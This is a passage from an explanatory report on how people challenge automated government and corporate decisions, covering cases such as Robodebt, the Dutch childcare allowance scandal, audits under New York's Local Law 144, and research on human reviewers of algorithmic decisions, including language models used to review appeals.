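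Claimants also faced a deadline in court. People who want to sue the state of Michigan must normally give notice within six months. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action filed in 2015, an appeals court counted from the date of the fraud notices and ruled in 2017 that the claimants were too late. The state's supreme court reversed this in 2019, holding that the six months began when the state took their money. In 2022 it allowed them to seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

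### The Dutch courts

Parents in the Netherlands with childcare costs receive an allowance from the tax authority, which used a risk-scoring model to choose applications for closer checks. The model considered whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Most of the financial harm came afterwards, when officials reclaimed the entire year's allowance from parents who could not prove that they had paid their own share of the costs in full. A parent who had received €10,000 and had a €500 gap in their records could owe all €10,000.

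Parents could object to the authority, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. Many did, but for years it made little difference. The appeal system was independent and open to the public, but the Council of State accepted the officials' harsh reading of the law, under which parents had to repay in full, and the lower courts mostly followed it. An observer relying on overturn rates would have concluded that the authority's decisions were sound.

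The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament then uncovered much more. The Council of State abandoned its strict interpretation of the law in October 2019, and later acknowledged that it had kept to it for too long. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported on what it called an unprecedented injustice. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government, which resigned a month later. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the authorities have since recognised many more.

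### What appeals achieved and what stopped the schemes

| | People affected | Formal challenges | What preceded the change | How long the practice lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Child Benefit | about 14,400 eligible claimants | over 500 reconsiderations | phone calls, press reports | under 3 months |
| Robodebt | 433,000 | at least 424 tribunal losses for the department | test cases in court | over 4 years |
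| Australian cancellations | 964 | no clear count | government pause | over 2 years |
| MiDAS | about 40,000 | no clear count | federal lawsuit | about 2 years |
| Dutch childcare | 26,000 on an early estimate | many, mostly unsuccessful | ombudsman, press, parliament | most of a decade |

Appeals helped individuals in Britain and Australia. The Robodebt claimants who went to the tribunal were often right, and so were many of those who challenged HMRC's pilot decisions. But an ordinary appeal does not seem to have made the agency stop in any of these cases. An agency that loses an appeal only has to correct that claimant's file, and it can go on correcting files one at a time indefinitely without examining the method that produced the decisions.

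Journalists were the quickest to recognise that separate complaints had the same cause. HMRC's press office told The Detail that it had identified no wider problem beyond Northern Ireland, but two days after the first story the reporters had found cases in England. They had an advantage over reporters on Robodebt because each HMRC letter named a trip, and anyone could see that a missing return flight was poor evidence of emigration.

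Litigation took years, but it led to compensation in Australia and Michigan and a ruling that the Australian government could not ignore. HMRC's counts became public through letters to a parliamentary committee and written questions from MPs, and the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) is a further inquiry into the scheme. The National Audit Office published its findings later, eight months after HMRC had stopped, but without them the public would probably not know about the workshop in May or the accidental five-year search.

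Individual challenges were still useful. The journalists needed parents who were willing to talk, and the Federal Court case began with one woman's debt. These challenges had a wider effect because somebody outside the agency collected them or took one to a court whose ruling would apply to everyone.

These cases also cannot show how often fraud detection systems fail. They are well known, and researchers choose them, because they failed badly. Royal commissions rarely examine a system that works well, or one that wrongly stops payments to ten people a week in different towns. HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries find nothing wrong in about half of cases, and hardly anyone outside HMRC has heard of them. To estimate a failure rate, investigators would need to audit a random sample from a full list of the systems that benefit agencies use.

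## Compliance studies: how many required audits are carried out

Few governments have the full list of systems needed to audit a random sample. For hiring software, New York City instead passed a law requiring employers to commission a yearly audit of the tools they use and publish the results. Researchers have counted the published audits several times since the law took effect in July 2023. Every count has been low, but nobody knows how many audits the law required.

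### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing it, although the figure may help someone sue under another law.

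The audit examines the system as a whole, so nobody re-examines individual rejections. Rejected applicants don't gain a right to human review either. Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that employers must offer an alternative to the software only if another law, such as one on disability, requires it.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as if they were applying for jobs. The employers were a random sample from a list of 511. Most of the list came from the university's records of who had hired its recent graduates, so the sample provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers checked the students' findings.

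Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. The rates were almost the same among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time.

The true rate of posting could be lower. The list of 511 deliberately included 14 employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot study, and a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them on average. Without them, the rate could be nearer 2%. On the other hand, the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants. They may also have missed audits on hard-to-find pages. When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied, and two of those supplied an audit that the search had not found.

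### Why a missing audit may be lawful

Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language but considers a couple of other factors equally important. That company is exempt, and it is unclear how anyone would find out if its hiring managers in fact paid most attention to the AI.

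Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

An employer without a posted audit may also use no such software, may not know about the law, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They can report the share of employers that have confirmed their compliance, but not the share that are breaking the law.

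Some employers probably hide bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had impact ratios below four fifths. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were that low. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer with a poor ratio could reasonably decide that publishing it is riskier than not complying. The published audits therefore have their own selection effect, and probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

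### Later counts

The numbers grew slowly over the next year:

| Date | Published audits found |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 14 employers and 5 software vendors |
| September 2024 | 25 companies, two of which had removed theirs |
| November 2024 | 44 reports from 31 organisations |

The first row comes from the pilot study by Wright and colleagues. The second comes from a crowd-sourced tracker described in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The third comes from *Auditing the Audits*, which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues presented in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on algorithmic fairness. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

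The law requires a new audit each year that the employer uses the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool. Earlier audits are also hard to check because some organisations posted the new audit at the same web address and overwrote the old one.

The 44 reports contain 116 audits, and 53% of those include at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because a single audit contains many ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread over a large share of audits.

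The ratios themselves are often unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, most had not. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these gaps could matter, using the same kind of best and worst cases as for unappealed denials. If a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and half of the group with the highest selection rate, the ratio is 0.9. But if another 50 applicants did not give their race and all of them were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6, if none of them were selected, to 1.27, if all were. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the rest, the share would drop to 28%.

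Some audits contained almost no information about hiring. Employers may use "test data" if they have too few real applicants, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Employers may also pool their data with data from other users of the same software, so the published ratio could be based on few or none of the employer's own applicants.

### The city finds one problem and the state finds 17

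The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective.

The department had received two complaints in that time, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). That number means little, because when the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, nine never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

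The department had also reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints, and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging compliance.

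The 17 are potential violations, and the department could still show that some were lawful. But the 32 companies came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits, so all of them had made some attempt to comply. The Comptroller's result does not cover the much larger number of employers with no published audit.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, train staff and monitor whether employers renew their audits. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations. It also said that it saw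 no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints.

Lack of money and expertise was a problem. Mayuga (2025), then the department's commissioner, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it could, but rarely did.

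Its resources have since improved. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. More investigators could find employers that hide bad audits, but would have a harder time with employers that say their software is only one factor among several.

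Connecticut's new law on hiring software, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but does not require audits. Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that employers must instead give notice, and that courts may consider evidence of bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test their software, whereas in New York a published test mainly exposes them to lawsuits. Connecticut's approach may also mean that only favourable tests become public.

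### The city's own software

New York City has also had trouble keeping track of the software its agencies use. The Comptroller reported in August 2026 that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from a 2023 audit. It still had no complete inventory of AI tools and no formal process for public concerns about them, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. Smart Cities Dive notes that the city had not yet created procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, though it has required roughly the same of private employers since 2023.

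The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. A law passed in 2025 requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to assess agencies' tools and handle complaints. By late August the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

### Audits of very large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the total number of services that must be audited is known. The European Commission publishes a list of the very large platforms and search engines, and each must have an independent audit at least once a year. Anyone can use the list to check for missing reports.

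The platform chooses and pays the auditor, usually a large accounting or consulting firm. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the act bars fees that depend on the result and bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The firm also cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year. But an auditor that wants to keep a client still has some reason to be lenient.

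The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that broke one rule gets the same overall opinion as one that broke twenty. The conclusions on particular duties, such as the many negative ones that KPMG found on complaint handling, are therefore much more informative.

A platform that receives anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It must say how it will carry them out, or explain why it won't and what it will do instead. A negative opinion does not itself result in a fine, because only the European Commission can fine a very large platform for breaking these rules, and it must first carry out its own investigation.

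The audits did not prompt the two best-known cases, which began before platforms published their first audits in late 2024. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and against Meta, partly over its complaint system, in April 2024. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, and Meta's case over complaints ended in the binding commitments of November 2026. The audits may well have led to less visible improvements, but the main public account of these is the platforms' own description of their response.

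### Public registers and impact assessments

Several governments ask their own agencies to publish information about their algorithms in registers. As with Local Law 144, the questions are who decides whether a system is covered and how many systems are missing.

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or testing. They reported 433, of which only about 5% were in the public algorithm register, though registration was not yet legally required. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. The total of 433 depends on what the organisations chose to report.

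Since early 2024, UK central government departments have had to publish records of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. The Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had been published by January 2025. More have appeared since, but without an independent count of the tools in use, it isn't possible to tell from the register's growth how complete it is. The way an agency describes its own processes could also affect what gets recorded. HMRC, for example, insisted that its Child Benefit checks involved no automated decision-making.

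Canada requires federal agencies to complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result, before they start using an automated system to make or support a decision about someone. The answers place the system on one of four levels, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. Agencies have published only a few dozen assessments since the rule took effect, while the government's AI register, launched in late 2025, lists over 400 systems. Most of these may not need an assessment, because many do things like translating text. An outside auditor would have to go through the register to find out which ones do.

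US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. In December 2024 they listed more than 1,700 and classified 227 as affecting people's rights or safety. The White House replaced these classifications in April 2025 with a single category, "high-impact" AI. This covers any use in which the software's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, benefits or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place for these uses, including human oversight and a way to appeal where appropriate. They can waive a safeguard by giving written reasons.

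The term "principal basis" gives agencies much the same discretion as New York's employers have. An agency that says its staff treat a score as one factor among many may not have to apply the safeguards. The inventories include a question about whether people affected by a high-impact use can appeal. A "yes" means that a formal appeal route exists, but the form doesn't cover how many people have used it or how often they won. Likewise, a report of human oversight doesn't show how closely anyone looks at each case.

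### Whether a completed audit finds or fixes anything

Full compliance with Local Law 144 would still leave a good deal of discrimination undetected. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how, using records of about four million job applications from 2018 to 2022. Software from one company, pymetrics, screened all of them for 156 employers and recommended some applicants based on how they played online games.

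Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. An audit that pooled the data, as New York allows, would find no problem. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, 136 of the 772 jobs with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Correcting for the chance results expected from so many tests left 10.6% of the jobs. Only 40% of applicants gave their race, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the pooled and separate results is large.

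An audit can also miss exclusion that happens outside the software. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) studied 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial database and draw up shortlists for employers. Men and women did about equally well overall, but women were noticeably less likely to be shortlisted for jobs with mid-range salaries. People aged 55 and over did not appear in the records, although they made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have revealed their absence, because these audits do not cover age and only include people who reach the tool.

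The Dutch Court of Audit has also tested individual systems, and found in 2022 that six of the nine government algorithms it had selected failed its basic requirements. Because of that selection, the result is not a failure rate for Dutch algorithms in general. It is still much less favourable than the results of most audits that New York employers have paid for and published.

There is much less evidence that audits lead to repairs. In Barcelona, the gap between men and women in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but this happened before the audit's findings were published. It is hard to tell from the 13 pairs of New York reports from consecutive years whether employers improved their tools. Some of the second reports seemed to use data from the same period as the first, and without version numbers Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether the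 software had changed.

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. This decision affected its New York applicants, but a count of published audits would not distinguish the employer from one that ignored the law.

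## Experiments and field studies of human review

Individual review usually ends with a person looking at a file in which software has already suggested an answer. Reviewers may show automation bias, deferring to the software and examining the case less closely than they otherwise would. They may also make the opposite error, an unwarranted override, by rejecting a correct output.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the software gave no alert. In a commission error, someone follows the software's advice even though it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. For example, an insurance reviewer makes a commission error by upholding an automated refusal when the file shows that the patient meets the criteria.

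Most of this research concerns people who see a recommendation before they make the first decision, not people who hear appeals. An appeal reviewer may have more time, new evidence and a complaint that points to the mistake, but may also be reluctant to contradict a colleague. The experiments are therefore only a rough guide to appeals, and apply more directly to a clerk who approves software's recommendation before the decision letter goes out.

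### The case against human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when they mostly cannot. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release. Training does not remove automation bias, and explaining the software's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

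Green also argues that a rule requiring human oversight can make faulty software seem safe to adopt, and that it shifts the blame for mistakes from the agency's leaders to frontline staff who have little power over the system. He would instead require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval before they use the software.

He is no more hopeful about review on request, because many people don't know how to ask for it, the remedy can be slow, and the reviewer may be no better than the original official at recognising when the software is wrong.

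### Professionals with an AI adviser

In a later, much larger test, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants, either for a job or for a loan.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done five minutes of arithmetic and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained software on these results to predict who would do well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

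| Average result of chosen applicants | Loan repaid, per 100 lent | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI's own recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI's own recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals did no better than chance, and the AI's advice did not help because they mostly ignored it. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The table probably overstates the AI's performance somewhat, because the software was trained on the same 528 people and the researchers did not test it on new ones.

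The AI's advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Those without AI preferred a woman to an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI. The generic AI rated men and Germans more highly, and the professionals who used it chose fewer Italians. The generic AI's effect on the choice of women is less certain. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, reports that it turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. In the main analysis of the full report, the preference only weakened, though it clearly reversed among male professionals.

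The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI and rated the two equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which one could lead them to discriminate. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission unit that ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

This experiment therefore supports Green's conclusion, but automation bias does not explain the result. The overseers trusted the AI too little, yet their decisions still reflected some of its discrimination. The generic AI also gave the more profitable advice, so anyone who noticed the discrimination had a financial reason to accept it. The researchers interviewed 13 professionals afterwards, who generally said that their employer's interests came before their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

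The design gave the overseers little chance to add anything. They saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI had used. A real loan officer might know that an applicant's drop in income was due to parental leave, but nobody in the experiment had information of this kind.

### Recruiters who can add candidates

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a field study from Denmark, has a more encouraging result. It compares how often qualified men and women were selected for 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact them about vacancies. Since 2023, software has first offered the recruiter a list of candidates, which the recruiter may use or skip.

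Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the software did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

The recruiters chose when to use the software, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed in other ways. Jobindex, where Kaya works, also hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, whereas participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see gender. Hiding it may have improved fairness as much as human judgement did. The Danish recruiters could also add people the software had missed, which a reviewer limited to approving or rejecting recommendations cannot do.

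Better software may make human review worse. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when both used a better one. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". If this is common, reviewers will tend to be least attentive when the software makes few mistakes, and the mistakes it does make will be harder to catch.

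### Judges who override risk scores

US courts have produced the most detailed evidence on overrides. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see a score that predicts whether the person will miss court or be arrested again, but can disregard it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on such tools in *Man and Machine*.

The first randomised field trial, covering 1,891 cases, compared decisions judges made with a score to decisions they made without one. Judges with the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not differ significantly from the rates without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign in this literature that judges rely too much on the tools. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing even declined over time.

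Reviewers can differ widely even when review has no effect on average. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied overrides by 62 bail judges. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so some reviewers can improve on a tool, though the exact share is uncertain because 10% is only about six judges.

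Researchers who measure this face the selective labels problem again, and they too get around it by comparing judges who differ in leniency. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and many defendants have the same risk score. When judges release 60% of this group, 24% of those released miss court or get arrested. The rate is 23% for judges who release 80% and 22.5% for those who release 90%. Extending the line to 100% suggests that 22% would have missed court or been arrested if judges had released the whole group.

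The tool gives all these defendants the same rating, so releasing some of them at random should also produce a failure rate of 22%. A judge who releases 80% and sees only 18% of them fail must be using helpful information that the score lacks. If 26% fail instead, the judge's choices are worse than random.

The calculation assumes that cases are assigned at random, that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge, and that judges are trying to prevent the outcome being measured. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant to protect a witness would look incompetent if researchers counted only missed court dates.

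Both groups of judges had information beyond the score, but the better judges seem to have relied on more relevant facts. They were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

Whether a reviewer improves on a tool also depends on how good the tool is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine learning model could have reduced crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, so overriding the model would usually be a mistake. But in a comparison of cash bail decisions, a simpler and widely used score made more mistakes than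 the judges did and was unnecessarily harsh, so overriding it would often be sensible.

### An accidental test in child welfare

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a child abuse hotline see a risk score and decide whether to investigate the family. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault to test whether the workers could recognise the errors.

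Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. Green mentions this result but thinks other evidence outweighs it.

A later study of the same county by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation, which the workers reduced to nine. The workers were clearly not just repeating the score, though the smaller gap does not prove that more of the decisions were right.

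Hotline workers hear the caller and can read records that the score summarises badly. The bail judges who beat their tool also had useful information of their own, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had none. Green's critique seems right about the average reviewer, and especially about one who sees only the software's inputs and output. It is too pessimistic about reviewers who have relevant information that the software lacks, and who have the authority to act on it.

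Even good reviewers can only help with the cases they get, and a review that finds a fault may still have no effect. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, checking drafts did not appreciably change how many decisions the courts sent back.

### Human in name only

Some human reviewers add nothing because their institution gives them no time, information or authority. This is hard to establish from outside, as Meta's median of 54 minutes for complaints illustrated. Some regulators treat very frequent agreement with the software as a warning sign in their guidance. But a reviewer who nearly always agrees may be careless or may have very good software, and a quota of overrides would probably lead reviewers to override correct decisions.

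*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that proving software unduly swayed a reviewer requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. People may not agree on the right answer to a question such as whether a hiring decision was fair. The analysis concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

Institutions could get better evidence by occasionally giving reviewers files with a known mistake. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to check that staff are paying attention. The fault in Allegheny County tested reviewers in much the same way by accident.

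In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees on its risk team had examined the evidence, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision. The court therefore treated the account closures as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gave the drivers a right to information about how Uber had reached them.

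Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review", and stressed that the ruling concerned only a few drivers. Later that year a district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not giving two drivers the information they were due. The appeal ruling is important mainly because it required Uber to prove that the review was real. The drivers had never seen the review, so they could hardly have proved that it wasn't real.

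American patients have made similar allegations about health insurers. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests or procedures that Cigna considers appropriate for it. Company doctors then sign the refusals. According to internal documents obtained by ProPublica, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 refusals at a time in about ten seconds.

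Patients repeated these figures in a class action, where they remain allegations. Cigna replied that PXDX is simple sorting software, not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that the check happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of the claims but let others proceed, including the argument that the patients' plans required a medical director to judge whether care was necessary. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

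If the figure of 1.2 seconds is accurate, the doctors cannot have read the files. Some refusals could still be right, because a rule that matches codes correctly gives the right answer without a doctor. But a later reviewer would have no reason to treat a doctor's signature as evidence that the doctor had checked the refusal.

Families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care, allege that it has a 90% error rate. They base this on the share of appealed denials that the company or a judge reversed, so the figure is an overturn rate among appeals, not an error rate. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, which would mean that about 0.18% of patients had a denial reversed.

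UnitedHealth says that it uses nH Predict to help staff plan care, not to make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on what UnitedHealth promised its members about who would make the decisions, so the court can examine the doctors' role without having to calculate the tool's accuracy.

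### What people make of a review

Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) tested several ways of appealing against a decision by social media moderation software. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision seemed, and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these ratings compared with having no appeal.

Participants' appeals suggest one reason. Besides objecting to the decision itself, many questioned whether the platform should remove such content, whether software should make the choice, and why other users had not been penalized for worse posts. An appeal reviewer who applies the existing rules to one post cannot resolve these broader objections.

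Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that people value human involvement in some circumstances. They interviewed 21 holiday-rental hosts, then asked 223 participants to judge a city's search for illegal holiday rentals, carried out either by software alone or by a human and software together. Participants considered the combination more able and more benevolent, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also saw more integrity in it. Those who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker thought the process fairer. Whether the software followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities made no clear difference.

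Two earlier studies found that adding a human did not make decisions seem fairer. In both, the human just supervised the software, and in one the human stepped in only when its output was uncertain. Perhaps people care more about who makes the decision than about whether a human supervises it.

However, people's perceptions of a review are a weak test of whether it corrects mistakes. Yurrita and colleagues' participants read a description of a process but did not see how well it worked. A company whose reviewers approve every decision could use the same description and presumably get the same ratings. An appeal system that people dislike may still pay those who were wrongly refused money.

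To contest a decision, a person also has to notice that something is wrong. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders, ran an online experiment to test whether explanations help. Participants saw algorithm-assisted credit decisions, some of which contained an error in the data or in how the algorithm had used it. How a decision was explained significantly affected how well participants judged it. But the effect varied with the type of error, in ways the researchers had not anticipated, so no style of explanation was best in every case.

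Laws such as Colorado's require companies to describe a decision in plain language. The experiment gives regulators a reason to test whether the actual letters make mistakes easier to spot, as lawmakers might reasonably assume. It is also a problem for Shavell's argument that wrongly treated people will be the ones to appeal, because an explanation can make a bad decision look sound.

### Language models as appeal reviewers

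Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are now used on both sides of an appeal. Patients use services such as Fight Health Insurance to draft letters contesting an insurer's refusal. This makes appealing easier for everyone, whether or not they were wrongly refused, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau already blames AI tools for some of the many duplicate complaints about credit files. Institutions that receive more appeals than their staff can read have a reason to automate the reading too.

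*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a language-model system for appeals by online sellers. Two of the three authors work at Amazon. When a seller appeals against a marketplace penalty, one employee reviews the appeal, and a second reviews it again if the first rejects it. The system is designed to predict the second employee's decision. It finds similar past cases, identifies the checks reviewers made in them, such as confirming an invoice with the supplier, and searches the new file for evidence of those checks. If a vital check is missing, it requests more information instead of deciding.

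The first test used 27 cases, of which the human reviewers had decided 19 in the seller's favour. The paper reports agreement with the second reviewer of 95.8% for the full system and 70.8% for a language model without these additions. Those percentages match 23 and 17 cases out of 24, not 27, whereas the results for some of the other methods match a total of 27. If the totals did differ, the comparisons between methods are unreliable. The sample is also so small that, even with agreement in 23 of 24 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 79%.

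A larger live trial in early 2026 covered 136 cases. The paper gives the agreement rate as 96.3% in some places and 97.1% in others, but its detailed results support 97.1%, or 132 cases. The system never approved an appeal that the human rejected. It rejected one that the human approved, and it asked for more information on three that the human rejected.

A system can agree with human reviewers often and still be wrong. If the second reviewers habitually distrust invoices from small suppliers, a system that learns from their decisions will reproduce that bias and score well for it. The agreement rate would also be inflated if the reviewers saw the system's answer before giving their own, because agreement caused by automation bias would count as accuracy.

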